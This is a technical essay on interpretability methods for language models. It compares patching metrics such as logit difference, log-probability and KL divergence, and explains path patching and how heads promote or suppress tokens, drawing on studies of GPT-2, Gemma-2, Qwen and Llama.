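Some studies include several alternatives in the metric. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) sorts a model's stated confidence into ten classes and subtracts the mean logit of the nine alternatives from the logit of the original class. Lowering one alternative's logit by 1.25 then raises the metric by only 0.14, so no single alternative can dominate it. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) uses questions with four options and subtracts the change in the mean logit of all four from the change in the correct option's logit. The stated reason is that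 some components may support the correct answer by lowering the logits of the wrong ones, and measuring only the correct option's logit would miss them.

The persona study's metric therefore counts suppression as success by design. Raising the correct option's logit by 1 scores 0.75, lowering one wrong option's logit by 1 scores 0.25, and lowering all three wrong options' logits by 1 scores 0.75. That is sensible for studying which answer wins, but testing whether a head picks a word requires separating a rise in the correct option's logit from a fall in the wrong ones. Neither of these baselines includes any token outside the set of possible answers.

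### When damage looks like recovery

General damage to the model can also suppress the competitor, even when no component does so specifically. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this false positive.

The size of this effect is easy to underestimate. Suppose a patch halves every logit's distance from the average, turning 2, 4 and 3 into 2.5, 3.5 and 3. The logit difference rises from −2 to −1, which is a gap recovery of 20%, and the patch has supplied no information about the program. If it flattened the output entirely, the logit difference would be 0 and gap recovery would be 40%. In general, complete flattening recovers

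−(corrupted logit difference) / (clean − corrupted logit difference)

which is 50% whenever the two runs favour their own answers equally strongly. Under denoising, a recovery of 25.4%, the figure for "break" in the keyword study, is therefore small enough for damage alone to produce it. That is no evidence that damage did produce it, but the percentage can't rule it out.

Log-probability helps here because a patch that flattens the output almost completely raises the logit difference but sharply lowers the target's log-probability. A uniform output over Gemma-2's vocabulary would give each token a log-probability of −12.5, compared with −2.4 for "continue" in the corrupted run of the example. Heimersheim and Nanda rate log-probability and probability as safe from this kind of false positive, the logit difference as exposed to it, and a single logit as "maybe" exposed. The safe rating seems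 slightly generous for mild damage, since a patch that does little more than weaken one confident wrong answer resembles patch B and raises the target's log-probability.

A direct test is to patch in something of the same size that carries no information. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) does this in Qwen2.5-7B. It patches only the part of the activation that lies along certain learned directions, then repeats the patch with a random vector of the same length and with a random set of directions whose contribution has the same length. For the keyword heads, this test would replace the change in a head's output with a random vector of the same length. If the random vectors recover 20% of the gap, a 25% recovery from the real change is weak evidence that the information in that change matters.

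Heimersheim and Nanda still trust the logit difference most when metrics disagree. One of their reasons is that a researcher can choose which two tokens to compare and so exclude components that raise both, which log-probability does not allow. Another is that the logit difference registers partial effects, while a measure such as accuracy changes only when the top token does. The last is that a head can add a fixed amount to the logit difference, but not to a probability.

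One patching experiment on GPT-2 medium, where the model must name the city of the Eiffel Tower, illustrates the differences between the metrics. The rank of the correct answer jumps at around layer 15, when the answer's logit passes those of its last rivals, and barely changes otherwise. Around layer 17, a modest rise in the logit difference produces a large rise in probability. After that layer, log-probability flattens out. The layer that looks most important therefore depends on which metric is plotted.

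The argument about additivity works well for ranking heads. It is weaker when the question is what a particular head does, because the false positives are then the cases at issue. Heimersheim and Nanda themselves advise checking the individual logits or log-probabilities, and calculating many metrics at once, which takes little compute compared with running the model.

### How far the metric changes the findings

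Zhang and Nanda measured how much the choice between probability and logit difference affects patching results. They re-examined other researchers' claim that GPT-2 XL retrieves a fact mainly while processing the last token of the subject, such as the last piece of a landmark's name. They patched the MLPs in groups of five adjacent layers, at every position in the prompt, and added up the effects over all layers. Then they divided the total at the last subject token by the total at the middle subject tokens.

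With word-swapping as the corruption, the ratio was 4.33 for probability and 1.22 for logit difference. With random noise, it was 1.74 and 0.77. The last token therefore matters more than four times as much as the middle ones when measured by probability under word-swapping, but less than they do when measured by logit difference under noise. The pattern also held for other group sizes and in GPT-J. These ratios don't show which metric is right. But probability is exponential in the logits, so it exaggerates the effect of patches that come close to changing the answer, and a sharp peak in probability may be partly due to the scale.

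Their second finding concerns two heads in GPT-2 small that make the right name less likely. With word-swapping, patching detected both heads when the effect was measured by logit difference, but missed head 11.10 (layer 11, head 10) when it was measured by probability. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect lay more than two standard deviations from the average over all heads. The average change in probability was 0.003 and the standard deviation was 0.015, so a harmful head had to lower the probability of the right name by more than 0.027. That probability was only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so the head had to reduce it almost to zero to be detected. Head 11.10 lowered it by 0.022.

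Under random noise, the correct name started with a probability of 0.13, which left more room to fall, and the probability metric detected both harmful heads. Zhang and Nanda then replaced all the names in the sentence with unrelated ones, which lowered the original name's probability to 0.0005. Probability now detected neither head, but the logit difference still detected both. They point out that a probability cannot fall below zero, so once the corruption has brought it close to zero, it can't reveal a component that would lower it further.

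When any head lowers a token's logit by 1, the drop in probability depends on the starting probability. A probability of 0.49 falls to 0.26, a drop of 0.23, while a probability of 0.03 falls to 0.011, a drop of 0.019. The head's contribution is the same in both cases, but the measured effect is twelve times smaller in the second. In the keyword task, the corrupted prompt may make "continue" very improbable, so a denoising experiment scored by probability could easily miss a head that lowers the logit of "continue". Scoring by log-probability would avoid this problem because log-probability has no lower bound.

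Zhang and Nanda also tested KL divergence from the clean run's output and found both harmful heads with it under either corruption. They consider it a reasonable metric for finding circuits. Because it compares the whole output with the clean output, it reflects changes in "other". In the three-token example, patch A closes 51% of the divergence from the clean output and patch B closes 35%. But KL divergence combines all differences into one number, including those unrelated to the two keywords.

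### What to report for each patch

Heimersheim and Nanda suggest keeping the results in a large table with a row for each patch and a column for each metric. For a claim about whether a head promotes a keyword, the columns would include at least these:

- Δz for the target and Δz for the competitor, in raw logit units as well as in percentages of the gap, with a note on whether the logits are centred and, for Gemma-2, whether they come from before or after the cap.
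- The change in the target's log-probability, and the most probable token before and after the patch.
- The average Δz of the control tokens and their range, with the list of tokens fixed in advance.
- The spread of each of these over the individual prompt pairs, and the number of pairs left out. (The Qwen experiment dropped pairs with small gaps, for instance, and kept 229 of 256 in one task.)

An average logit difference can hide quite different behaviour across sentences. The notebook for the TransformerLens library reports an average of 3.55 over eight Mary-and-John sentences, but the individual values run from 1.72 to 5.77, or in odds, from about 6 to 1 up to about 320 to 1. The eight sentences form four pairs, identical except for which of the two people is the giver. For Dan and Sid, the logit difference is 1.72 when the answer is "Dan" and 5.28 when it is "Sid". Some of this gap may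 come from a fixed bias towards one name. According to the notebook, a constant in GPT-2's final normalisation favours "John" over "Mary" by 1 logit in every sentence. Such constants cancel in the average because each pair is tested both ways. But in all four pairs the value is higher when the answer is the second name mentioned, so word order may also contribute.

The loop keywords could have the same problem, since the model may favor "break" or "continue" regardless of context. A study should therefore use equal numbers of prompts that call for each keyword and report the results for each separately.

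For the patch, a scatter plot of the individual pairs would be more informative than any average. The horizontal axis would show the change in the "continue" logit and the vertical axis the change in the "break" logit, both measured from the controls. Pairs would lie along the horizontal axis, right of zero, if the patch promotes "continue"; along the vertical axis, below zero, if it suppresses "break"; and along the diagonal if it moves both logits together. If half the pairs behaved like patch A and half like patch B, the average changes would be +0.625 and −0.625, which would match none of the pairs.

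## Heads that write a token and heads that steer other heads

Suppose patching a head raises the logit of "continue" relative to every control token. The head may have written a vector that points towards "continue", or it may have changed what a later head wrote. Ordinary activation patching cannot distinguish these cases because every later component responds to the patch. Path patching separates them by restricting the head's altered output to one route.

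### Path patching step by step

Wang and colleagues introduced the technique in their work on the Mary-and-John sentences. It needs an original prompt, a new prompt, a sender (the head under test) and a receiver. The receiver is either the final residual stream or the query, key or value input of a later head. The researcher then does the following:

1. Run the model on both prompts and save the output of every head.
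2. Start another run on the original prompt. Give the sender its saved output from the new prompt, and hold every other head at its saved output from the original prompt.
3. Let the model recompute the MLPs and the normalisation steps, which can respond to the sender's altered output.
4. Record what arrives at the receiver.
5. Run the model on the original prompt once more, replace only the receiver's input with the recorded value, and let the model compute everything after it as usual.

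Because step 2 freezes the other heads, the sender's altered output cannot reach the receiver through them. If the receiver is the final residual stream, the change in the logits is the sender's direct effect. If the receiver is a later head's query, the change in the logits is the part of the sender's effect that passes through that query.

In a hypothetical example, the query of a later head L depends on the output of an early head E. On the clean prompt, E adds 0.2 to the logit difference, L adds 3, and the rest of the model adds 1. If E's output is replaced with its output from the corrupted prompt, E adds nothing and L adds −1.

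| Where E's corrupted output goes | E adds | L adds | Rest adds | Logit difference | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (clean run) | 0.2 | 3 | 1 | 4.2 | |
| Everywhere (ordinary patch) | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −4.2 |
| To the logits only | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4.0 | −0.2 |
| To L only | 0.2 | −1 | 1 | 0.2 | −4.0 |

Nearly all of E's effect passes through L, although the ordinary patch makes E look like the most important head in the model. The two path effects add up to the total only because everything in this example is a simple sum. MLPs and the final normalisation usually make the sum of the path effects differ from the total.

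The direct effect Wang and colleagues measure is broader than DLA because they recompute the MLPs. If a head writes a vector that a later MLP converts into a higher logit for "continue", path patching includes this in the head's direct effect, even though the head's DLA may be zero. Excluding that route would require freezing the MLPs too.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths through a network. Their running example has two layers, f0 and f1, each of which adds its result to the stream:

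output = f1(f0(x) + x) + f0(x) + x

The input x appears four times, once for each path from input to output. Giving each appearance its own label makes it possible to change one path and leave the rest alone:

output = f1(f0(x3) + x2) + f0(x1) + x0

An ordinary patch of f0 changes both x1 and x3. Changing only x3 tests whether f1 uses what f0 wrote, and changing only x1 tests what f0 contributes without f1.

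A hypothesis in this framework is a list of the paths that matter. The researcher feeds a different prompt into all the other paths and measures how much the output changes. To express the result as a percentage, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues divide the average change by the change when every path gets the different prompt, then subtract the ratio from 1. A score of 100% means that the unlisted paths made no difference.

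They tried this on induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. If "Nathan" appears early in a text, such a head makes "athan" more likely after a later "N". In a small model with two attention layers and no MLPs, they tested a simple hypothesis about what feeds the values, queries and keys of two induction heads. It explained 64% of the effect for the values, 49% for the queries and 53% for the keys, but only 28% when they applied it to all three at once. They raised the combined figure to 73.5% by adding more paths in three rounds. The last round came from noticing that one of the two heads also made tokens more likely if they had occurred before, even when they didn't continue a repeated sequence. A head can therefore write the right answer directly while still doing something cruder than the task requires.

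Path patching shares some limits with ordinary patching. It misses whatever the two prompts have in common, and a set of paths can pass the test without being complete. For example, if a behaviour depended on a majority vote among identical components, any majority of them would explain it fully. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues define localisation as finding which parts of a network matter, without considering what those parts compute. *The Same But Different* (2024), which compares language models trained in different languages, likewise notes that path patching on its own "only identifies important heads", so showing that a head writes a particular word takes further evidence.

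### Name movers write the answer

The Mary-and-John task is called indirect object identification (IOI) because the missing word is the indirect object of the last clause. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits and traced GPT-2 small's solution to 26 attention heads in seven classes.

They began by path patching every head to the final residual stream at the last position. The new prompt kept the sentence but replaced its names with three random ones, which removes the information that identifies the recipient. Only a few heads, all in the final layers, had a large direct effect on the logit difference between the two names. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 lowered it sharply, so these heads normally favour the right name. (Two others work against it.)

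Wang and colleagues guessed that the three heads attend to a name and copy it, so they called them name movers. On average, the heads put 0.59 of their attention on the recipient's name. The researchers then compared the attention on each name with the projection of the head's output onto that name's unembedding vector. Over 500 samples, more attention to a name went with a stronger push towards that name, with a correlation above 0.81. These projections ignore the final normalisation, but they found similar correlations when they approximated it.

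Some other feature of the sentence could still affect both quantities and produce a correlation. The next test avoids this by leaving out the head's actual attention pattern. Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP and multiplied it by the head's value and output matrices, as if the head attended only to that position. They then applied the final normalisation and the unembedding, and counted how often the same name was among the five highest logits. This copy score was above 95% for all three name movers and below 20% for an average head.

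Together these results are strong evidence that the name movers write the answer. The path patch shows that their outputs affect the logits without passing through later heads, and the copy score shows that their weights turn a name into a higher logit for that name. But a head with a high copy score would copy either "John" or "Mary", so whether its output favours the right name depends on where it attends, and therefore on its query.

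### S-inhibition heads change where name movers attend

To find what controls the name movers' attention, Wang and colleagues path patched earlier heads to the name movers' queries. They focused on queries because the value matrices already appeared to do plain copying, and because the recipient's name comes so early in the sentence that its keys probably contain little information about the task.

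Four heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) had a significant effect by this route. Patching all four made the name movers attend less to the recipient and more to the first mention of the giver. Wang and colleagues call them S-inhibition heads because they normally reduce attention to the name of the subject of the last clause. The S stands for that subject. On average, the four heads put 0.51 of their own attention on the second mention of the subject's name.

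They convey two kinds of information. The token signal concerns which name to avoid, and the position signal concerns which place in the sentence to avoid, whatever name stands there. Wang and colleagues separated the two by saving the four heads' outputs on altered sentences and patching them into the original. Replacing the names with random ones leaves only the position signal intact. Swapping the order of the names in the opening clause inverts the position signal but keeps the token signal. Making the recipient the giver inverts both. The logit differences after each patch, including combinations of these changes, were:

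| Token signal | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Inverting the position signal alone puts the wrong name ahead, while inverting the token signal alone does not. Inverting both makes the wrong name about 24 times as probable as the right one. The name movers then attend to the giver and copy that name. The six results are roughly the sum of ±2.31 from the position signal and ±0.99 from the token signal, which contributes zero when it is random.

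The position signal seems to work like a pointer and probably encodes relative position, because lengthening the start of the sentence while keeping the distance between the giver's two mentions left the logit difference almost unchanged (3.57 against 3.56). The signal comes from even earlier heads that detect the repeated name. When Wang and colleagues patched those heads from sentences with altered positions, the logit difference fell by at least 88% of the drop caused by patching the S-inhibition heads. Patching from sentences with a different repeated name in the same position caused less than 8% of that drop.

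In this experiment, patching four heads moved the logit difference by 6.7, almost twice its original size, mainly by changing which position other heads copied from. A large effect on the choice between two words is no evidence that the patched heads wrote either word. The 25.4% recovery for "break" in Gemma-2 2B could also come largely through other heads, even though the researchers chose the five patched heads by DLA.

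It is also debatable which group of heads in GPT-2 small selects the name. The name movers fit the working definition of a selecting head, since their output favours whichever name is correct in context. But that sensitivity to context comes from the S-inhibition heads, which determine the choice of position before any name mover runs. The answer depends on whether "select" refers to the decision, which the S-inhibition heads make, or to the output, which the name movers produce.

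### Mediation and amplification

Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two arrangements that look identical under ordinary patching. In mediation, component A affects the output through component B. In amplification or calibration, A affects the output directly, while B also reads from A and boosts or partly cancels the effect. Suppose that patching A raises the logit difference by 2:

| Arrangement | Direct effect of A | Response of B | Total |
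|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 0 | +2 | +2 |
| Amplification | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Cancellation | +3 | −1 | +2 |

An ordinary patch of A gives 2 in every row. A path patch from A to the logits, with B frozen, gives 0, 1 and 3. The first row is the only one where A acts entirely by steering B. In the last row, A's direct effect on the logits is larger than the effect measured by the ordinary patch.

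A head can also strengthen a signal by changing another head's attention. Wang and colleagues found three heads that affect the S-inhibition heads' keys, and hypothesized that these heads amplify the position signal from other heads.

### Patching queries, keys, values and outputs

A head's output depends on where it attends and what it retrieves from there, so patching the output changes both. Patching the query changes which keys the head matches, patching the keys changes which positions match the query, and patching the values changes what the head retrieves from those positions.

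In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) patched these parts separately in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes images and text. Each image is a strip of panels, each containing a shape and a letter. The model has to answer questions such as "What is the letter inside the star?"

The prompts are designed so that the answer shows what the patch transferred. For example, suppose the target prompt asks for the star, and its image has the star in panel 2 and the heart in panel 5. The source prompt asks for the heart, and its image has the heart in panel 4 and the star in panel 6. If the patch transfers only the source's request, the model should give the letter from panel 5 of the target image, where the heart is. If it transfers only the source's layout, the answer should come from panel 6. If it transfers the location selected in the source run, the answer should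 come from panel 4.

At the word naming the shape, the researchers found 16 "binding heads" whose outputs transfer that place. Separate searches over queries and keys found mostly the same heads. In terms of the example:

| Patch at the word "star" | Panel of the target image that supplies the answer | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs of 16 heads | 4 (the source's chosen place) | 85.9% |
| Queries of 8 heads | 5 (the source's request) | 81.0% |
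| Image keys of 8 heads | 6 (the source's layout) | 83.1% |
| Those queries and keys together | 4 (the source's chosen place) | 95.0% |
| Image values of the binding heads | 2 (no change) | 95.4% |

Patching the outputs alone would have shown only that the binding heads have a large effect. The other rows show that these heads match a request against a layout and pass on a location, while the letter itself comes from elsewhere. Measuring only the logit difference between two letters could not have distinguished heads that pass on a location from heads that write the letter.

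A second group, the relay heads, carries the location to the colon where the answer begins. Patching their values moved the answer to panel 4 in 87.5% of cases. A third group, the 32 "gaze heads", then reads the image at that location. Patching their queries moved the answer to panel 4 in 74.0% of cases. Letting them read the source image's values produced the source's letter from panel 2 in 93.7% of cases.

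The researchers also tested directly for mediation by patching the binding heads as before while holding the gaze heads' queries at their original values. The model kept its original answer in 98.4% of cases. When they held the same number of random heads instead, the model still answered with the patched location in 86.5% of cases. The binding heads' effect therefore depends on the gaze heads' queries, much as the S-inhibition heads act through the name movers' queries.

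A head can supply the meaning of an answer, as the gaze heads do, while other components determine which token expresses it. In another version of the task, the model had to name a shape in English, German, French or Chinese. Patching the gaze heads' outputs from a question in another language about another image changed the shape in 82.0% of cases and never changed the language. Patching 16 other heads changed the language in 95.3% of cases and never copied the shape. The late MLPs combine the shape and the language into a word such as "circle" or "cercle".

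The researchers measured these percentages on 500 pairs of runs that they had not used to find the heads or to decide how many to patch, and they compared each group with random heads from the same layers. The tasks are artificial, though, and the results are for groups of heads, so they do not show that every head in a group does the same job.

### Tracking the count and promoting the wrong token

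A head that reads the right information does not necessarily promote the right token. Miller, Rai and Yao (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models in Syntactic Code Completion*, examined how CodeLlama-7b closes nested parentheses in Python, as in `print(str(1`. The model has single tokens for two, three and four closing parentheses, so it has to choose the right number in one step. The researchers wrote 168 prompts and compared the logit of the right token with that of the token with one fewer parenthesis.

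On prompts that needed two parentheses, head 0 in layer 30 and head 24 in layer 27 contributed most to the right answer. Both attended mainly to the innermost open function call, and Miller and colleagues concluded that both track how many parentheses the code has already closed. But the layer-30 head promoted the right number on every kind of prompt, while the layer-27 head always promoted two, which hurt when the answer was three or four.

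The layer-27 head would look like a selecting head if it were tested only on two-parenthesis prompts, because it attends to the relevant part of the code and its output favours the right token. Its output does not change to match the context, but this is visible only on prompts with other answers. If the head writes nearly the same vector whatever the count, patching it between a two-parenthesis prompt and a three-parenthesis prompt should have almost no direct effect.

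The evidence is stronger for what the heads promote than for what they track. The contrast in what they promote comes from projecting their outputs onto the tokens, which is a reasonable way to measure it. However, on four-parenthesis prompts the comparison token has three parentheses, so a negative score there shows that the layer-27 head favours three over four, but not that it favours two. The claim that both heads track the count rests on attention patterns. Miller and colleagues did no patching, so the heads might attend to the right function call without the count affecting what they write. Patching the heads' queries between prompts with different counts would test this.

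### Whether attribution can replace patching

Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) argue in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* that patching is the wrong tool for finding heads that resolve a conflict. Their models see a few worked examples with a hidden operator, such as "8 ? 6 = 14", and have to infer that "?" means addition. One of the examples follows a different rule. Across two tasks and four models, a single bad example lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average. When it turned a right answer into a wrong one, the wrong answer usually followed the bad example's operator (in 81% of cases for Qwen3-4B).

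Jiao and colleagues propose that the failure has two stages. Heads in early and middle layers encode the conflicting example, and late heads then fail to resolve the conflict in favour of the majority. Patching an early head with its output from a prompt where all the examples agree removes the conflict before it reaches the late heads, so the model answers correctly. Patching therefore flags the early head, even though that head does not resolve the conflict. Jiao and colleagues call these results systematic false positives and use logit attribution to find the late heads instead.

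The argument is right about ordinary patching. The patch measures the early head's real total effect on the answer, but that effect is not evidence that the head resolves the conflict. It would be the same mistake to conclude from a total effect that the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small write the name.

The objection applies to patching that measures total effects, but path patching avoids it, so it doesn't show that attribution is better than patching. Jiao and colleagues score each late head by how much its DLA for the correct rule over the wrong one falls when they introduce the bad example. Apart from the treatment of the final normalisation, this fall is the direct part of a patching effect. A path patch from each head to the logits would measure the same thing by intervening, and would not credit an early head for preventing a conflict in later heads.

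Attribution also doesn't show whether a late head's score fell because the head handles conflicting evidence badly or because earlier heads passed it the wrong conclusion. For example, inverting the S-inhibition heads' signals would make the name movers write the wrong name and score as highly susceptible, even though they would be copying exactly as before. Jiao and colleagues have evidence that late heads depend on early heads in their models. When they disabled the early heads, the scores of the top late heads fell significantly more than when they disabled random heads.

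They acknowledge that attribution "does not guarantee causal influence", so they checked the late heads by disabling them. In Qwen3-0.6B, disabling five of them improved performance on the corrupted prompts by a relative 10.3%. In Qwen3-4B the gains were under 2%, and in Llama-3.1-8B they ranged from 1.3% to 2.0%, with margins of error of about 1.4 points. Disabling random heads lowered performance in all four models, so the chosen heads differ from random ones. However, the evidence that they cause the failure is weak in the larger models.

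Disabling a head lets every later component respond, just as ordinary patching does, so this check also measures a total effect. The problem is smaller for late heads, which have fewer components after them. Path patching from the late heads to the logits would isolate their direct effect. Patching their queries, keys and values separately, as Gandikota and colleagues did, could then show whether these heads weigh the conflicting examples themselves or only pass on an earlier result.

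## Heads that lower a token's logit

Name movers raise the logit of the name they attend to. In the same path-patching experiment, Wang and colleagues found two heads in GPT-2 small, 10.7 and 11.10, that do the opposite, and called them negative name movers. Replacing these heads' outputs on the direct path to the logits increased the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one, so in an ordinary run the heads reduce it.

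The arithmetic is the same as for any other head. If position j holds token t, the head's contribution from that position to the logit of t is

A(i,j) · [O V x(j)] · u(t)

Attention weights are never negative, so the sign of a head's contribution to a logit comes from its value and output matrices. If these turn "Mary" into a vector that points away from the unembedding vector of "Mary", attending to "Mary" lowers its logit. With an attention weight of 0.6 and a dot product of −2 between the two vectors, the contribution is −1.2.

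Wang and colleagues checked whether the two heads do this for names in general by reversing the sign of the heads' combined value and output matrix and repeating the copy test they had used on the name movers. Reversing the sign turns the lowest logits into the highest, so the test roughly measures how often the name is among the five tokens the head would lower most. The negative name movers scored 98%, compared with 12% for an average head.

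It seems odd for training to produce heads that lower the right answer's logit. Wang and colleagues guessed that the heads let the model "hedge", because a confident wrong prediction gives a very high loss in training. They only tested sentences with the same structure, though, so they could not show what the heads do in other text.

### Copy suppression

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied head 10.7 on OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data. They concluded that the head mainly keeps the model from repeating words. In "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict a second "love". Head 10.7 picks up this prediction through its query, attends back to the first "love", and writes in the direction opposite to the unembedding vector of "love". This raises the probability of "war", even if the head writes nothing in favour of it.

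McDougall and colleagues used the weights alone to calculate what the head would write if it attended to each token in the vocabulary in turn. For 84.7% of tokens, the attended token was among the ten whose logits fell most. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the". On real text, the corresponding figure was 78.2% in cases where the head put more than 10% of its attention on a token.

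They tested the head's attention by using a token's unembedding vector as the query, to imitate a confident prediction of that token. For 95.7% of tokens, the best-matching key was that token's own. The matches were much worse when the query represented an input token instead of a prediction. This counts against the explanation that the head simply matches similar vectors, which was possible because GPT-2 uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding.

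Next they removed everything from the head except copy suppression. For each earlier token, they kept only the part of the head's output that pointed against that token's unembedding vector. They also kept only the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point, and replaced the output from the others with an average. They compared the resulting predictions with those from replacing the head's whole direct contribution with its average:

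effect explained = 1 − (KL divergence with only copy suppression kept) / (KL divergence with the head averaged out)

The result was 76.9%. On the 1% of predictions where averaging out the head made the most difference, it was 88.1%.

Zero is the wrong baseline for the 76.9% figure, because many other heads in the last three layers scored above 50% on parts of the same test. Head 10.7 still scored highest. The result also depends on the metric. Copy suppression accounted for 82% of the head's net effect on the training loss, but only 45% when McDougall and colleagues measured the absolute size of each change. Errors in opposite directions can cancel in the net figure.

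McDougall and colleagues also explain what the head writes better than they explain when it writes. When they recalculated the attention using only the predictions visible along the tokens' unembedding vectors, they recovered 25% of the effect. Adding related word forms and fitting a separate adjustment for every token raised this to 61%. Some other part of the query matters, and they do not know what it represents.

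The head often lowers the logits of related words too. After it attends to "prisons", for instance, it may lower "prison" more than "prisons". If Gemma-2 2B has similar heads, one that attends to an earlier "continue" could also lower "continued", which is another reason not to use "continued" as a control token.

Head 10.7 hurts GPT-2 small's predictions on almost as many tokens as it helps, but it helps on average. It also makes the model less overconfident, whereas most other heads make it more overconfident. This fits the hedging idea, but McDougall and colleagues say that the reduced overconfidence may be a side effect of copy suppression rather than the reason the head formed.

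### The same heads on facts and counterfactuals

In the Mary-and-John sentences, the token the model is about to copy is the right answer, so copy suppression lowers the right answer's logit. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, used prompts where the copied token is false, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small can continue with the fact ("Apple") or with the counterfactual in the prompt ("Google"), and it gave the counterfactual a higher probability in 96% of cases.

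Ortu and colleagues projected each head's output onto two tokens, the fact ("Apple") and the counterfactual ("Google"). Heads 10.7 and 11.10 supplied 33% and 37% of all the contributions that favoured the fact. Both attended mainly to "Google" rather than "iPhone", and they favoured the fact by lowering the counterfactual's logit. Their contributions to that logit were −1.13 and −1.05, the lowest of any heads in the model, and their contributions to the fact's logit were below the average for their layers.

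These are single logits, so a head that lowered every token's logit by about 1 would produce similar numbers. The comparison with the fact's logit helps rule this out, as does independent evidence from the weights that head 10.7 lowers the logit of the particular token it attends to.

Disabling both heads cut the share of factual answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. Ortu and colleagues also multiplied the two heads' attention to the counterfactual by 5, which raised the share to about 50%. The increase shows that the heads can have a large effect, but it doesn't measure their normal contribution, because multiplying by 5 turns an attention weight of 0.5 into 2.5, and a head can't produce a weight above 1 by itself.

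Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated the experiment and also turned the second sentence into a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?" They kept only prompts where GPT-2 small originally gave one of the two answers. They call the fivefold increase in attention an "ablation", although it strengthens the heads. The last column below is the total minus the two reported answers.

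| Prompt | Attention | Fact | Counterfactual | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sentence | Normal | 304 | 5,794 | 0 |
| Repeated sentence | Five times normal | 2,722 | 3,177 | 199 |
| Question | Normal | 2,158 | 2,171 | 0 |
| Question | Five times normal | 2,751 | 175 | 1,403 |

For question prompts, the change reduced the number of counterfactual answers by 1,996 but added only 593 factual ones. The other 1,403 prompts got a third answer. Dotsinski and colleagues take this as evidence that the heads suppress the counterfactual, since heads that promoted the fact should have produced more factual answers. However, an attention weight far outside the normal range might also disrupt the output in other ways, so the counts alone are not conclusive. The researchers report that 94% of the answers were factual after the change, but that percentage excludes the third answers, and the figure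 for all question prompts was 64%.

Lowering the counterfactual's logit puts the fact ahead only if the fact's logit was already high enough. More than half of the original prompts were about vehicles or computers, and many named the maker in the product, as in "Honda Aviator" or "Microsoft Office 2007". Boosting the two heads put the fact ahead in those categories and in one about the internet and telecoms. In every other category, the counterfactual still had the higher logit most of the time. A fact that appears in the prompt probably starts with a higher logit, so a smaller drop in the counterfactual's logit is enough.

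The finding did not carry over well to a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. Dotsinski and colleagues found only one head in it that contributed strongly to the counterfactual answer. Disabling that head had a mild effect, as did boosting the two heads that contributed most to the factual answer. The share of factual answers rose from 15% to 22%. Either the choice between the two answers depends on more heads in that model, or projecting head outputs onto tokens misses the heads it depends on.

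Whether these heads help or hurt depends on which token the researcher calls the target:

| Prompt and scoring | Token the heads lower | Target token | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | "Mary" | "Mary" | Falls |
| iPhone, scored for truth | "Google" | "Apple" | Rises |
| iPhone, scored for following the prompt | "Google" | "Google" | Falls |

Two heads that count as helpful on the iPhone prompt count as harmful on the same prompt when the scoring changes. The term "negative head" is therefore clear only alongside the token whose logit the head lowers. In the first row, the heads lower the answer's logit, but usually not by enough to change the model's answer.

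### Suppression without a known mechanism

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) examines why language models fail to count letters, as in "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The Llama, Qwen and Gemma-2 models tested, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, had accuracy near the 33% expected from guessing among 1, 2 and 3. But simple classifiers trained on the models' activations could recover the right count at the end of the word with over 80% accuracy in most layers, even when the model answered wrongly.

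To find where the answer went wrong, Datta and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the final normalisation and the unembedding to the residual stream at an earlier layer, as if the model stopped there. At each point, they subtracted the probability of the right count from that of the count the model eventually gave. In Qwen2.5-3B, this gap widened by about 4 percentage points at the second-to-last MLP, 9 at the last attention block and 8 at the last MLP. In Llama 3.2 3B, nearly all of the widening came from the last MLP (7.5 points), and the last attention block added only 0.2.

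Datta and colleagues call this suppression, but the gap also widens when a component promotes the wrong count. Suppose the logits of "1", "2" and "3" are 1, 1 and 0, and the right answer is "2". Raising the logit of "1" by 1 cuts the probability of "2" from 0.42 to 0.24 without changing the logit of "2". Datta and colleagues acknowledge that their measure covers both kinds of change. Qwen2.5-3B nearly always answered "1", so promotion of "1" is at least as plausible as suppression of the right count. Copy suppression is unlikely because the prompts contain no earlier digit for a head to attend to.

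They also tried activation patching, which they describe as "less precise" for this purpose. One late attention head in Qwen2.5-3B gave a negative recovery of about 10% to 15%, but otherwise the signs of suppression were weaker than with the logit lens. They do not explain the difference where they report it, but their set-up suggests two reasons.

Patching misses a component that pushes towards "1" on every prompt, because its output is much the same in both runs. The logit lens compares successive points within one run, so it can detect a constant push. The prompts also differed between the two methods. The logit-lens results come from prompts the model got wrong, while each patching pair needed a clean prompt where the right count scored higher than the average of its two main rivals. That rule excludes many of the prompts where suppression should be strongest.

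The advantage of the logit lens here is that it can find constant biases. It does not help determine whether a bias lowers the right answer or raises a wrong one, at least when the result is a difference between two probabilities. To determine this, Datta and colleagues would need to report the change in each count's logit relative to control tokens.

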